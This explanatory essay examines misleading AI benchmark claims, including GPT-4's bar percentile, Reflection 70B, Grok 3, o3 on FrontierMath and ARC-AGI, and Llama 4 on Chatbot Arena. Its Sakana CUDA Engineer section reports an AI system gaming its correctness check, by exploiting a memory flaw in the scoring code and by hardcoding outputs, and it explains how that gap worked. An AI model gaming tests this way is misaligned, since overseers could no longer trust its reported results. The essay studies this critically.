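A score can mislead even when the questions are new. OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the US test for aspiring lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito had run the exam with two co-authors from Casetext, a company that sells legal AI. Katz's university, Illinois Tech, published *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, which repeated the 90th-percentile figure. The team's draft paper gave the percentile only in a footnote.

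Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged GPT-4's reported bar exam percentile in a May 2023 working paper of the Institute for Law & AI, which a journal published the following year. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that OpenAI's technical report described its percentiles as conservative but cited no source for the bar exam figure. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, so people estimate them from old charts for the similar Illinois exam.

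GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400. On the Illinois chart for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. Martínez worked out where the same score would rank in other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
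| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July figure comes directly from another Illinois chart. Martínez had to estimate the figure for first-time candidates. He assumed that their scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 287.6 and calculated the spread from New York's pass rate. By this estimate, GPT-4 outscored 62% of first-time candidates.

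The last row follows from the one above it. The usual pass mark is 270, and about 31 of every 100 first-time candidates score below it. That leaves 69 who pass. Of the 62 candidates below GPT-4, 31 failed, so only the other 31 belong in the new comparison:

(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) ≈ 45%

The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, which differs slightly from its own results. GPT-4's score is the same in every row. The last row is the most relevant to whether GPT-4 could replace a lawyer, since people who fail the exam don't normally become lawyers. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez suggesting a comparison with either first-time candidates or those who passed.

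Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th percentile, telling Reuters (*Stellar or so-so?*, 2023) that the figure was conservative. They had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have harmed students' learning. Neither point addresses the repeat candidates. They planned to clear up "confusion and misunderstanding" in the final version of their paper. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters.

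Martínez also checked the score by retesting GPT-4 on the multiple-choice half. It answered 75.6% of the questions correctly, almost the same as the 75.7% in the original study. The wording of the request affected the score more than he had expected from that study. GPT-4 scored 70.9% with a bare instruction to answer the question and 79.5% with detailed instructions and worked examples. Among first-time candidates, those scores correspond to the 64th and 87th percentiles.

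GPT-4's essay scores were less certain. Katz and his colleagues had graded the essays by comparing them with good answers from Maryland instead of using the official marking guide. They were lawyers but reported no training as bar examiners, and at first they knew which essays GPT-4 had written. If official examiners would have marked the essays differently, GPT-4's total of 298 would change, and so would its rank in every group.

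## Claims challenged within days by users and rivals, September 2024 to February 2025

Martínez published his challenge to GPT-4's bar exam percentile about two months after OpenAI's announcement. Users and rivals took only days to challenge three later claims, because each developer had published a downloadable model, thousands of programs or a detailed chart that they could check. Two of those claims were false. In the third case, the numbers on the chart may all have been correct, but it left out a score readers needed for a fair comparison.

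### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, chief executive of the AI writing start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as "the world's top open-source model". Davison's *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices* also quotes his claims that it "beats GPT-4o on every benchmark tested" and "clobbers" Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model nearly six times its size. Shumer said he had started with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and trained it to check its own answers before giving them. The training data came from Glaive, a start-up founded by Sahil Chaudhary.

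VentureBeat's *Meet the new, most powerful open source AI model in the world* (2024) repeated Shumer's benchmark scores for Reflection 70B and declared "a new king in town". VentureBeat later explained in *Reflection 70B model maker breaks silence amid fraud accusations* that it did not have the time or resources to run its own benchmarks, and that most developers it covered had been forthright.

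Shumer had also put the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, so anyone with enough computing power could rerun the benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models and the services that host them, posted its first result on 7 September. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Reflection scored the same as the older Llama 3 70B and well below Llama 3.1 70B, the model Shumer said he had improved. VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud* (2024) reports that Reddit users cited a separate comparison of the models, which also suggested that Reflection came from Llama 3.

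Shumer replied the same day that something had gone wrong during the upload and that HyperWrite's internal version might perform better. Artificial Analysis then tested a private version over the internet and on 8 September reported "impressive performance", though still below Shumer's claims. But it could no longer verify which model it was testing. It asked why Shumer had published a different version and why he hadn't released the weights of the better one. Further uploads followed, and Artificial Analysis again reported significantly worse results for the latest one, in an update that a Hugging Face user, Enigrand, reposted in *Third party evaluation on this so-called "LLM"*.

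Users also suspected that the private version was passing their questions to Claude, Anthropic's model, and deleting the name from the replies. Some answers seemed to refer to Claude, while others skipped the word "Claude", and the private version seemed to split text into tokens differently from the model Shumer had described. If the users were right, the impressive results came from Anthropic's model. On the evening of 8 September, an X user named Shin Megami Boson posted a long list of screenshots and accused Shumer of fraud.

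Shumer apologised on 10 September, writing that he "got ahead of" himself. Chaudhary, who had run the service on Glaive's computers, denied using any other company's model but admitted that he had supplied the benchmark scores and could not reproduce them. Glaive stood to gain from a successful launch, and Shumer later disclosed an investment in it that he described as small.

Nearly a month after the launch, Chaudhary published a post-mortem along with the weights, training data and scoring code. According to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024), he had found a bug in how the scoring code handled responses from an outside service. The bug had inflated some scores, including those on the two maths tests, MATH and GSM8K.

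| Benchmark | Claimed in September | Chaudhary's revised score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.94% |
| GPQA (science) | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91% | 89.02% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 99.2% | 95.22% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13% | 87.63% |

A scoring bug could explain the drops, but not why Artificial Analysis had found the first upload no better than Llama 3. Chaudhary blamed that result on a hasty release, before which he and Shumer had not checked that people could download and run the model. Yuchen Jin, whose company Hyperbolic Labs rents out computing power, pointed out that Chaudhary claimed to have reproduced all but two of the original scores when at least four had changed. Jin had worked late to host Reflection for the public, so he had reason to want it to succeed.

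Chaudhary said some of the odd references to Claude were reproducible, which would make them a quirk of Reflection itself. A Reddit user objected that a month was long enough to train a new model with that quirk. Anyone can test the model released in October, but such tests can't establish which model answered people's questions in September. Only records from Glaive's servers could settle that, so the accusation of fraud remains unproven.

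Artificial Analysis tested the model people could download in September and found that it fell short of Shumer's claim. Shumer promised to be more careful in future, according to The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance* (2024). When Chaudhary published the post-mortem, Shumer said he was still trying to reproduce the scores himself.

### Sakana's CUDA Engineer

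On 20 February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a graphics chip. AI developers usually rely on the kernels in PyTorch, a popular programming library. Sakana claimed that its system could make common PyTorch operations run 10 to 100 times faster (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*).

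Those were exceptional cases even by Sakana's own figures. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system achieved a median speed-up of 1.34 times on the 250 tasks of KernelBench, a public benchmark. At that rate, an operation still takes about three-quarters of its original time. Excluding the 64 tasks on which the system failed to match PyTorch raised the median to 1.52 times.

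The system asked several language models for new kernels, discarded any that gave wrong results, and showed the models the fastest remaining ones as examples for the next round. The correctness check is crucial in this design because a kernel can run faster by skipping some of the work. A search that tries thousands of kernels and keeps the fastest tends to find any gap in the check.

*Kevin* (2025), a paper about training a model to write kernels, describes one such gap in KernelBench's scoring code. The code ran PyTorch's version of the operation and then the new kernel, which could receive the same memory for its output with the correct answers still in it. A kernel that calculated only part of the result would then pass, because the old answers filled in the rest. The paper's fix was to run the new kernel first.

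A Twitter user called @main_horse tested some of Sakana's kernels and helped establish that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the scoring code. Sakana's description of the flaw fits the one in *Kevin*, but is too brief to confirm that they are the same. The user didn't need Sakana's cooperation, because the company had published about 30,000 kernels with their measured speeds. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark covered the discovery in his newsletter, Import AI (2025), on 24 February. He called some of the kernels "bogus" but still found some of the results impressive.

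Sakana had reason to be careful. Halfacree's original article mentions that the company had already caught the system reusing results from an earlier PyTorch run and thrown those results out. Lange, Prasad and colleagues also knew that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had removed trivial or abnormal tasks from KernelBench. They kept the tasks unchanged to simplify comparison with other results, and relied on spot checks of their best kernels.

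Sakana's admissions grew over the following days. A version of the paper that thanks @main_horse says the system escaped the correctness check in "a small percentage of cases". In a statement that Halfacree added to his article on 24 February, Sakana said "a number of cases" and conceded that the system could also exploit flaws in the tasks themselves. Sakana apologised and promised to revise its results. According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Ha told Nikkei Asia that the gains would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", which is a speed-up of 1.1 to 2 times.

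The revision appeared in September 2025. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of the system with newer language models, so their figures do not directly correct those from February. The average speed-up across 200 KernelBench tasks was 3.13 times. It fell to 1.49 times when they removed the more than 80 flawed tasks. They used a language model to identify tasks with an inefficient PyTorch version, so another reviewer might have removed a somewhat different set.

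Two of their examples show how a kernel can produce the right answer and still give a meaningless speed-up. One task is to multiply a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off its diagonal, by an ordinary one. If the first has n rows and columns and the second has m columns, full multiplication takes n²m steps, but scaling each row of the second matrix gives the same result in nm. KernelBench's PyTorch version did not use this shortcut, and a kernel that did was 51 times faster. In February Sakana had advertised a gain of about 57 times on diagonal matrices. A programmer could have got much of that gain by using the shortcut in PyTorch.

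The other task ends with softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into proportions adding up to 1. Here the list contained only one number, so the result was 1 whatever the input. A kernel with that value written into it ran 124 times faster than PyTorch. Lange, Sun and colleagues describe both kernels as cheating, which seems harsh for the first one, and the bigger problem was the tasks themselves.

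They also built a stricter benchmark, on which the best speed-up was 2.5 times. Some kernels lost their advantage when the inputs differed in size from those used during the search. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) treats this as a specification failure and proposes requiring correctness tests to include input sizes the kernel's author has not seen.

Sakana AI's *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* page now carries the revised paper's abstract instead of the original announcement. But in November 2025 the old results page by Lange and colleagues still advertised speed-ups of 381 and 147 times. The kernels remained useful to researchers who screened them. For *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), reviewers took the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each of 59 problems. If it gamed the test,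 they rejected it and moved on to the next one.

### Grok 3 and the 64-answer vote

Nobody had to rerun a test to object to the chart with which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promoted Grok 3 in February 2025. It appeared to show Grok 3 and the smaller Grok 3 mini beating OpenAI's o3-mini-high (o3-mini set to high effort) on the 2025 edition of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME. The exam had come out on 12 February, so the models had little opportunity to memorise it. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) gives these scores:

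| Model | Single attempt | Consensus of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | not on the chart |

An OpenAI employee objected on X that xAI was comparing its models' consensus scores with a single-attempt score for o3-mini-high. On single attempts, OpenAI's model scored higher than both of xAI's. The employee had an obvious interest in objecting, but readers could check the objection against xAI's own figures. xAI replied that OpenAI had drawn similar charts, which may be a fair complaint but doesn't make xAI's comparison more informative.

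A vote can add this much without any change to the model. On the AIME's 30 problems, an imaginary pattern of answers produces almost exactly Grok 3's two scores:

- On 20 problems the model is right every time.
- On 8 problems it gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time. The rest of its answers are scattered.
- On 2 problems it is never right.

The expected single-attempt score is

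(20 + 8 × 0.4) / 30 ≈ 77.3%

In a vote, the model loses one of the eight middling problems only if the common wrong answer catches up with the right one. Across 64 answers, the right one leads by an average of 64 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 12.8 votes. The standard deviation of that lead is

√(64 × (0.4 + 0.2 − 0.2²)) ≈ 6 votes

A lead of 12.8 is more than two standard deviations above zero, so the right answer wins about 98% of the time. The expected consensus score is then

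(20 + 8 × 0.98) / 30 ≈ 93%

How much a model gains from voting depends on the pattern of its errors. Grok 3 gained 16 points and Grok 3 mini gained about 9, a difference large enough to reverse their order. Nobody could therefore work out o3-mini-high's consensus score from its 86.6% alone. If it had gained as much as Grok 3 mini, it would have scored about 95% and finished ahead of both Grok models.

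xAI's chart was selective, but Grok 3 was a strong model. On the previous year's AIME, and on tests of science and programming, Grok 3 mini beat o3-mini-high in its usual mode, without the extra computation, according to *Grok 3 Scales Up*. The single-attempt gap on the 2025 exam was also small. The 4.6 points between o3-mini-high and Grok 3 mini amount to between one and two problems out of 30, too few to establish which model was better at mathematics.

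## OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI, December 2024 to April 2025

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI presented o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI said o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems by professional mathematicians. No earlier model had solved more than 2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

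ARC Prize joined OpenAI's presentation to announce o3's scores on ARC-AGI-1, the first of its puzzle benchmarks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule connecting each pair and apply it to a new grid. o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released earlier in 2024, had scored 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called the result a genuine breakthrough but said o3 still failed some very easy puzzles and was not yet a general intelligence.

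OpenAI did not release o3 to the public until 16 April 2025. Within a week, ARC Prize and Epoch AI, which built FrontierMath, had each tested the released version. It scored far below the December figures on both benchmarks. By then there had also been a dispute about who had paid for FrontierMath.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit, gets most of its money from the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, according to *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, it kept nearly all of the problems unpublished, and many readers assumed that no developer had them.

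OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath problems and owned them, as Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a planned holdout set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else, so OpenAI's competitors did not have the same access.

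The contract also barred Epoch AI from revealing OpenAI's involvement without permission. Epoch AI asked OpenAI for permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before the o3 launch. About seven hours before the presentation began, Epoch AI added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for "support in creating the benchmark". The sentence left out who owned the problems and who could see them.

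In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch AI using the name Meemi made the arrangement widely known in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. To prevent leaks, Epoch AI had told contributors to keep the problems off email and online editing tools and had them sign confidentiality agreements, but many did not know that an AI developer would receive their work. Meemi thought they should have known this before deciding whether to take part, and later added that people often accept lower pay from a nonprofit than they would for a company's project.

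Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in the comments. He said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the money, but that it "should have negotiated harder". By Epoch AI's own account, it could have told contributors that the sponsor was an AI company, as long as it did not name the company, but it told only some of them.

#### Whether OpenAI used the answers

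Besiroglu also wrote that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. One commenter urged him to get the agreement in writing. A FrontierMath contributor replied that a written promise would not be very reassuring either, because outsiders had no obvious way to check whether OpenAI had kept it.

Others pointed out that OpenAI could fit a model to FrontierMath without training on it, by testing every experimental version on the problems and keeping the changes that raised the score. A company without access to the problems would have to ask Epoch AI to run each test, which would be too slow.

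Nat McAleese of OpenAI also denied this, saying the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 (o3's predecessor) or o3 "at all". Meemi, who had passed on a second-hand report that OpenAI used the problems for validation, accepted that the report was wrong if McAleese was right. The timing supports McAleese's denial, since according to a commenter, mathematicians began writing the problems in about September 2024, which left OpenAI little time to use them before December. This argument does not apply to OpenAI's later models.

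Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of claims that human-level AI is close, told Fortune that OpenAI's presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful" and deliberately made the company look closer to that goal than it was. His request that OpenAI disclose the terms of the deal, and whether it had trained on the material directly or indirectly, was better founded than that accusation. OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about training when Meyer (2025) reported the dispute in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

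Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said his personal opinion was that the 25% score was legitimate and that OpenAI had not trained on the problems, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 itself. He also argued that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about internal test results, which is a weak argument for a score that OpenAI used in its marketing. OpenAI had also commissioned a further set of even harder problems from Glazer's employer.

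Glazer wanted to settle the matter with the holdout set. Besiroglu's apology suggested that this set was ready, but bruce pointed out in *bruce's Shortform* that Glazer had said it did not exist yet. Even when complete, it would give only partial protection, because OpenAI was to receive the 50 questions without the solutions and could in principle have hired mathematicians to solve them.

The scores Epoch AI published that spring came from a different set of problems, which it calls private because the public cannot see them. Still, the scores are some evidence that the released o3 had not learned the solutions to most of these problems, because a model that had would probably have solved many more.

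### A quarter of the problems or a tenth

Epoch AI published its o3 result on 18 April 2025, two days after OpenAI released the model. Epoch had already tested o3-mini, a smaller model released in January.

| Model | OpenAI's figure | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | over 25% (December preview) | about 10% (released version) |
| o3-mini, high effort | over 32% | 11% |

Publishing these figures embarrassed OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark, so Epoch AI's financial interest gives no reason to think it understated them. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI suggested several explanations for the gap. OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or more test-time compute. The two organisations had also used different sets of problems, with OpenAI's results coming from the 180 in a November 2024 version and Epoch AI's from 290 in a February 2025 version.

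Chance cannot account for the gap in o3's scores. If we treat the two sets as separate random samples of similar problems, the standard error of the difference between 25% and 10% is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 180 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 290) ≈ 0.037

or 3.7 points. The gap of 15 points is about four times as large. A difference that size would arise by luck less than once in 10,000 comparisons. For o3-mini, the gap of 21 points is more than five standard errors.

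The earlier 180 problems may have been easier on average, which the formula does not allow for. But this can't explain the whole gap either. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers, while 10% of 290 is only 29. Suppose the later set contained all of the earlier problems, and every one of the released o3's correct answers was to one of them. It would still have solved only

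29 / 180 ≈ 16%

of the earlier set. Ten problems are missing from the 290 because Epoch AI had made them public. If all ten came from the earlier set and o3 could solve every one, the total would be 39, still short of 45. The same calculation for o3-mini gives at most 18% before adding the public problems and 23% after, against OpenAI's 32%. (Epoch AI may have replaced some problems between versions, and its correction of errors in 42% of them in 2026 makes all these scores less exact.)

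The remaining possible explanations are the harness, the amount of computation and the model itself. OpenAI (2025) said o3-mini had reached 32% "when prompted to use a Python tool", meaning that it could write and run programs while working on a problem. Epoch AI's harness also lets models run Python, so the tool is unlikely to explain much of the difference. However, Epoch AI limited the number of tokens a model could use, which may have cut some promising attempts short in its earlier tests. It raised the limit tenfold, to a million, in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out.

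Glazer, who had the written reasoning from OpenAI's high-scoring o3-mini run, reported that OpenAI had given the model drastically more time to reason than users could get, and that the model often used this time to catch and correct its own mistakes. He was commenting on the post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, which had argued that more time would make little difference and was revised in response. Extra computation therefore probably explains much of o3-mini's high score, and it produced real solutions.

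OpenAI had also changed o3 before releasing it. According to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released version for cost, speed and everyday use, so its results might differ from those of the December version.

#### What OpenAI had disclosed

At the launch Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, said the company had obtained over 25% on FrontierMath internally, "with o3 in aggressive test-time compute settings". That qualification implied that ordinary users might not get the same result. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* concludes that 25% was probably an upper bound and that OpenAI had not exactly lied. The December results also included a lower figure for o3, roughly in line with Epoch AI's 10%.

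But OpenAI did not explain the difference between the lower and higher figures, and people repeated the higher one. Chen also compared the higher figure with the 2% he gave for "all offerings out there". A fair comparison would have given o3 and the other models the same amount of computation. Even 10% would have been impressive, at about five times the previous best.

The o3-mini claim is harder to defend, because it appeared in the announcement of a product that customers could use that day. OpenAI named the high effort setting, mentioned the Python tool and called the figures provisional, but did not say there that the model had reasoned for much longer than customers could make it. A customer who selected high effort and supplied a Python tool could reasonably have expected a score near 32%, but Epoch AI got 11% with both.

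The o3-mini scores also suggest that OpenAI's run was very unlike an ordinary test. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved more than 28% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, barely below its overall score. When Epoch AI tested o3-mini at medium effort, the model did much better on the easiest tier than on the other two. More computation may have helped most on the hard problems, or the 180 problems may have been an unusual mix. OpenAI published too little about its method for anyone to tell.

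OpenAI's released models were getting closer to the score it had claimed. o4-mini, a small model released alongside o3, scored between 15% and 19% in Epoch AI's April test, according to *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025). It outscored the larger and more expensive o3.

#### What a quarter of FrontierMath meant

The December score also misled people who accepted it as accurate. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* was written by a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (the leading contest for school students), who asked Glazer about the score the day after the launch. Glazer was shocked too, and expected o3 to "crush" the Olympiad.

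o3-mini's higher score then became available for comparison with its behaviour in ordinary use. To the author's knowledge, it could not solve a single recent Olympiad problem. On a Hungarian competition for schoolchildren, it did somewhat worse than the author had in ninth grade. These were informal trials through the normal chat interface, without the extra reasoning time that Glazer later described, so they say more about what users had than about the system OpenAI had tested.

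The form of the problems probably contributed too. A program grades FrontierMath, so each answer has to be a number or another exact object, whereas Olympiad contestants and research mathematicians write proofs. A model can sometimes find the right number by calculation or an informed guess without being able to prove it is right.

FrontierMath's first three tiers covered undergraduate, graduate and research-level questions, according to Scientific American, though OpenAI described the benchmark as "research-level mathematics". A model that scored 25% might therefore have solved a quarter of the research problems, or nearly all the problems it solved might have been easier ones, and readers could not look at the problems to find out.

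### The ARC-AGI preview and the product

ARC Prize ran the December test itself, on the 100 puzzles of its semi-private set. At OpenAI's direction, it tested o3 at two settings, one with 6 samples (separate attempts) per puzzle and the other with 1,024. The token counts ARC Prize published work out to about 56,000 per sample in both settings. The score was 12 points higher in the second setting, where o3 made many more attempts of about the same average length.

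The preview never went on sale, so ARC Prize could only estimate its cost from the prices of OpenAI's other models. Its latest estimates, from December 2025, are $26 a puzzle for the smaller setting and $4,560 for the larger, well below the $200 and $20,000 estimated in *ARC-AGI-2*. By comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. Only the 75.7% result fell within the $10,000 budget for its public leaderboard, but ARC Prize reported both scores and the number of samples. From then on, it required anyone reporting a score to state the cost as well.

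When OpenAI released o3 in April, it confirmed that this was a different model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives the results at the two lower of its three effort settings:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | not in the December test |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | not in the December test |
| Released o3, low effort | 41% | 1.9% |
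| Released o3, medium effort | 53% | 2.9% |

At medium effort, the released o3 answered 93 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%, well below the preview's.

ARC Prize introduced the harder ARC-AGI-2 benchmark in March 2025, so the scores on it do not contradict the December claim, but they are relevant to how people interpreted it. ARC Prize had predicted in December that o3 might score under 30% on the new benchmark even with high compute, while a smart person could still score over 95%.

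#### Why the high-effort scores did not count

ARC Prize also tried to test the released o3 at high effort, arguably the fairest comparison with the preview, but the model often timed out or failed to respond. It answered 37 of the 100 puzzles on ARC-AGI-1 and got 82% of those right.

The 82% accuracy looks close to the preview's scores, but the 37 puzzles it covers were not a random selection. Answers returned sooner were more often correct, and models at lower effort tended to fail the puzzles for which no answer was returned. In effect, the model had skipped many of the hard puzzles. It solved about 30 of the 37, so its score on all 100 could have been anywhere from 30%, if it would have failed every missing puzzle, to 93%, if it would have solved them all.

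ARC Prize published these partial results but kept them off its leaderboard and warned readers not to report them as scores. It applied the same rule to o4-mini, which at high effort had answered 29 puzzles with 89% accuracy. OpenAI had supplied credits for some of the testing, and ARC Prize had shared the stage with the company in December. Its decision to keep figures favourable to OpenAI off the leaderboard suggests that neither connection swayed its judgement here.

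#### Whether the preview cheated

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training set. ARC Prize publishes those puzzles for training, though some readers called their use cheating. The 100 test puzzles were different, each with its own rule to discover, so o3 could not pass by remembering answers. Practice also teaches a model basics such as the format for returning a grid. Specialised programs in ARC Prize's competition had trained on such puzzles for years, and few people considered that cheating.

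The better objection is that o3's training on ARC puzzles may account for part of its lead over other general models. ARC Prize presented its benchmark as a test of how well a system adapts to new tasks and compared o3's score with GPT-4o's 5%, but GPT-4o may not have been trained on the puzzles. ARC Prize disclosed o3's training in the first sentence of its results and admitted that it had not tested a version of o3 without that training, so it did not know how much the training had helped.

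The April test could not show how much training on ARC-AGI had helped the preview. OpenAI said it had not directly trained the released o3 on ARC-AGI, though the model's training data probably included some of the public puzzles from the web. The lack of direct training might explain part of the released model's lower score. But OpenAI had also given it less computation, added the ability to process images and tuned it for chat and other products, so nobody outside the company could work out how much each change had affected the score. Testing the preview without the ARC-AGI training, at the same two settings, would have isolated the effect of that training.

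The April results showed prospective customers that they would not get the system OpenAI had shown in December. They did not show that the December scores were false, and ARC Prize still describes the preview's scores as verified. In December, ARC Prize had expected performance at a given cost to improve dramatically within months or years. Later models have passed both of o3's headline scores. Epoch AI measured 38% for a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on its 290 FrontierMath problems, and ARC Prize has verified 98% on ARC-AGI-1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 a puzzle.

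## Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena, April 2025 to January 2026

In April 2025, Meta advertised Llama 4 with a Chatbot Arena score from a version that the public could not download. Developers could tune a model to voters' tastes and privately test many versions before choosing one, even though Chatbot Arena has no answer key that could leak into training data. By the end of the month, the dispute over Meta's model had spread to the leaderboard itself.

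### How votes become scores

Chatbot Arena users compare two anonymous answers and vote for one or for a tie, and each comparison they vote on counts as a battle. Ranking models by their share of wins would work poorly, because that share depends on which opponents each model faced.

LMArena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also ranks sports teams and video-game players. It gives every AI model a score and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores. If model i has the score Rᵢ and model j has the score Rⱼ, then on Chatbot Arena's scale

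P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

Two models with the same score each win half the time. A model with a 100-point lead wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%. A model with a 17-point lead wins only about 52% of the time.

Chatbot Arena calculates the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable, which lets it compare models that were never matched against each other. If model A beats model B 64% of the time, and B beats model C 64% of the time, then A is 100 points above B and 200 above C, and the formula predicts that A would beat C about 76% of the time.

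Chatbot Arena scores are estimates. Their standard error is about 347/√n points after n votes against evenly matched opponents, according to a formula in the appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues' study of the site. The error is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 points after 3,000.

A high score means that voters often preferred the model's answers. Some voters check the facts or run the code, while others may pick the friendlier or longer answer. A developer can therefore raise a model's score by changing the tone or length of its answers.

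### The experimental Maverick

Meta announced at launch that Maverick had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, enough for second place. People who tried both the Chatbot Arena version and the downloadable one soon noticed that the Chatbot Arena version wrote much longer answers and filled them with emojis. The two differed because Meta had used an experimental version on Chatbot Arena, which it disclosed in the announcement's small print.

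On 8 April LMArena publicly released more than 2,000 battles. In a statement reproduced on Willison's blog (2025), it complained that Meta had not interpreted its policy as it expected developers to, and said Meta should have been more open about having customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena promised to update its rules and to test the version of the model on Hugging Face. That version then ranked 32nd.

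This comparison was cleaner than those between o3 and its preview. Voters judged both versions of Maverick on the same site under the same scoring system, so a different harness or benchmark can't explain the fall. The result shows that second place belonged to a different product from the released Maverick, but it doesn't show that the released version was bad at programming or mathematics.

LMArena was partly responsible, because it had listed the experimental version on its public leaderboard and its rules did not specifically forbid customised models. It also had an interest in presenting the problem as Meta's misreading of those rules.

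#### The rumour about test questions

At the same time, an anonymous rumour circulated that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark test questions, which was a more serious accusation. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied it.

The Chatbot Arena episode doesn't support the rumour, because voters write their own questions and there was no fixed test to leak. Briefly's *Yann LeCun* reports that many outside testers got results on other benchmarks that did not match Meta's. Contamination could explain the mismatch, but so could different settings. An anonymous accusation is a reason to test for contamination, but it doesn't prove it. Since anyone can download Llama 4, researchers could look for memorised questions with a completion test like the one that exposed Qwen2.5.

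#### LeCun's account

In January 2026 the Financial Times published an interview with Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit". He said the team had "used different models for different benchmarks" to improve the scores. According to LeCun, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was "really upset" and sidelined the company's whole generative AI organisation.

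LeCun was describing a choice of versions, so his remark does not confirm the rumour about training on test questions. It may also add little to Meta's earlier disclosure, in small print, that it used a special version for Chatbot Arena. If LeCun meant that Meta also switched versions between its other benchmarks, that would be a new and more damaging admission. Briefly interprets him this way and includes Scout, another Llama 4 model, but the quoted words fit either reading.

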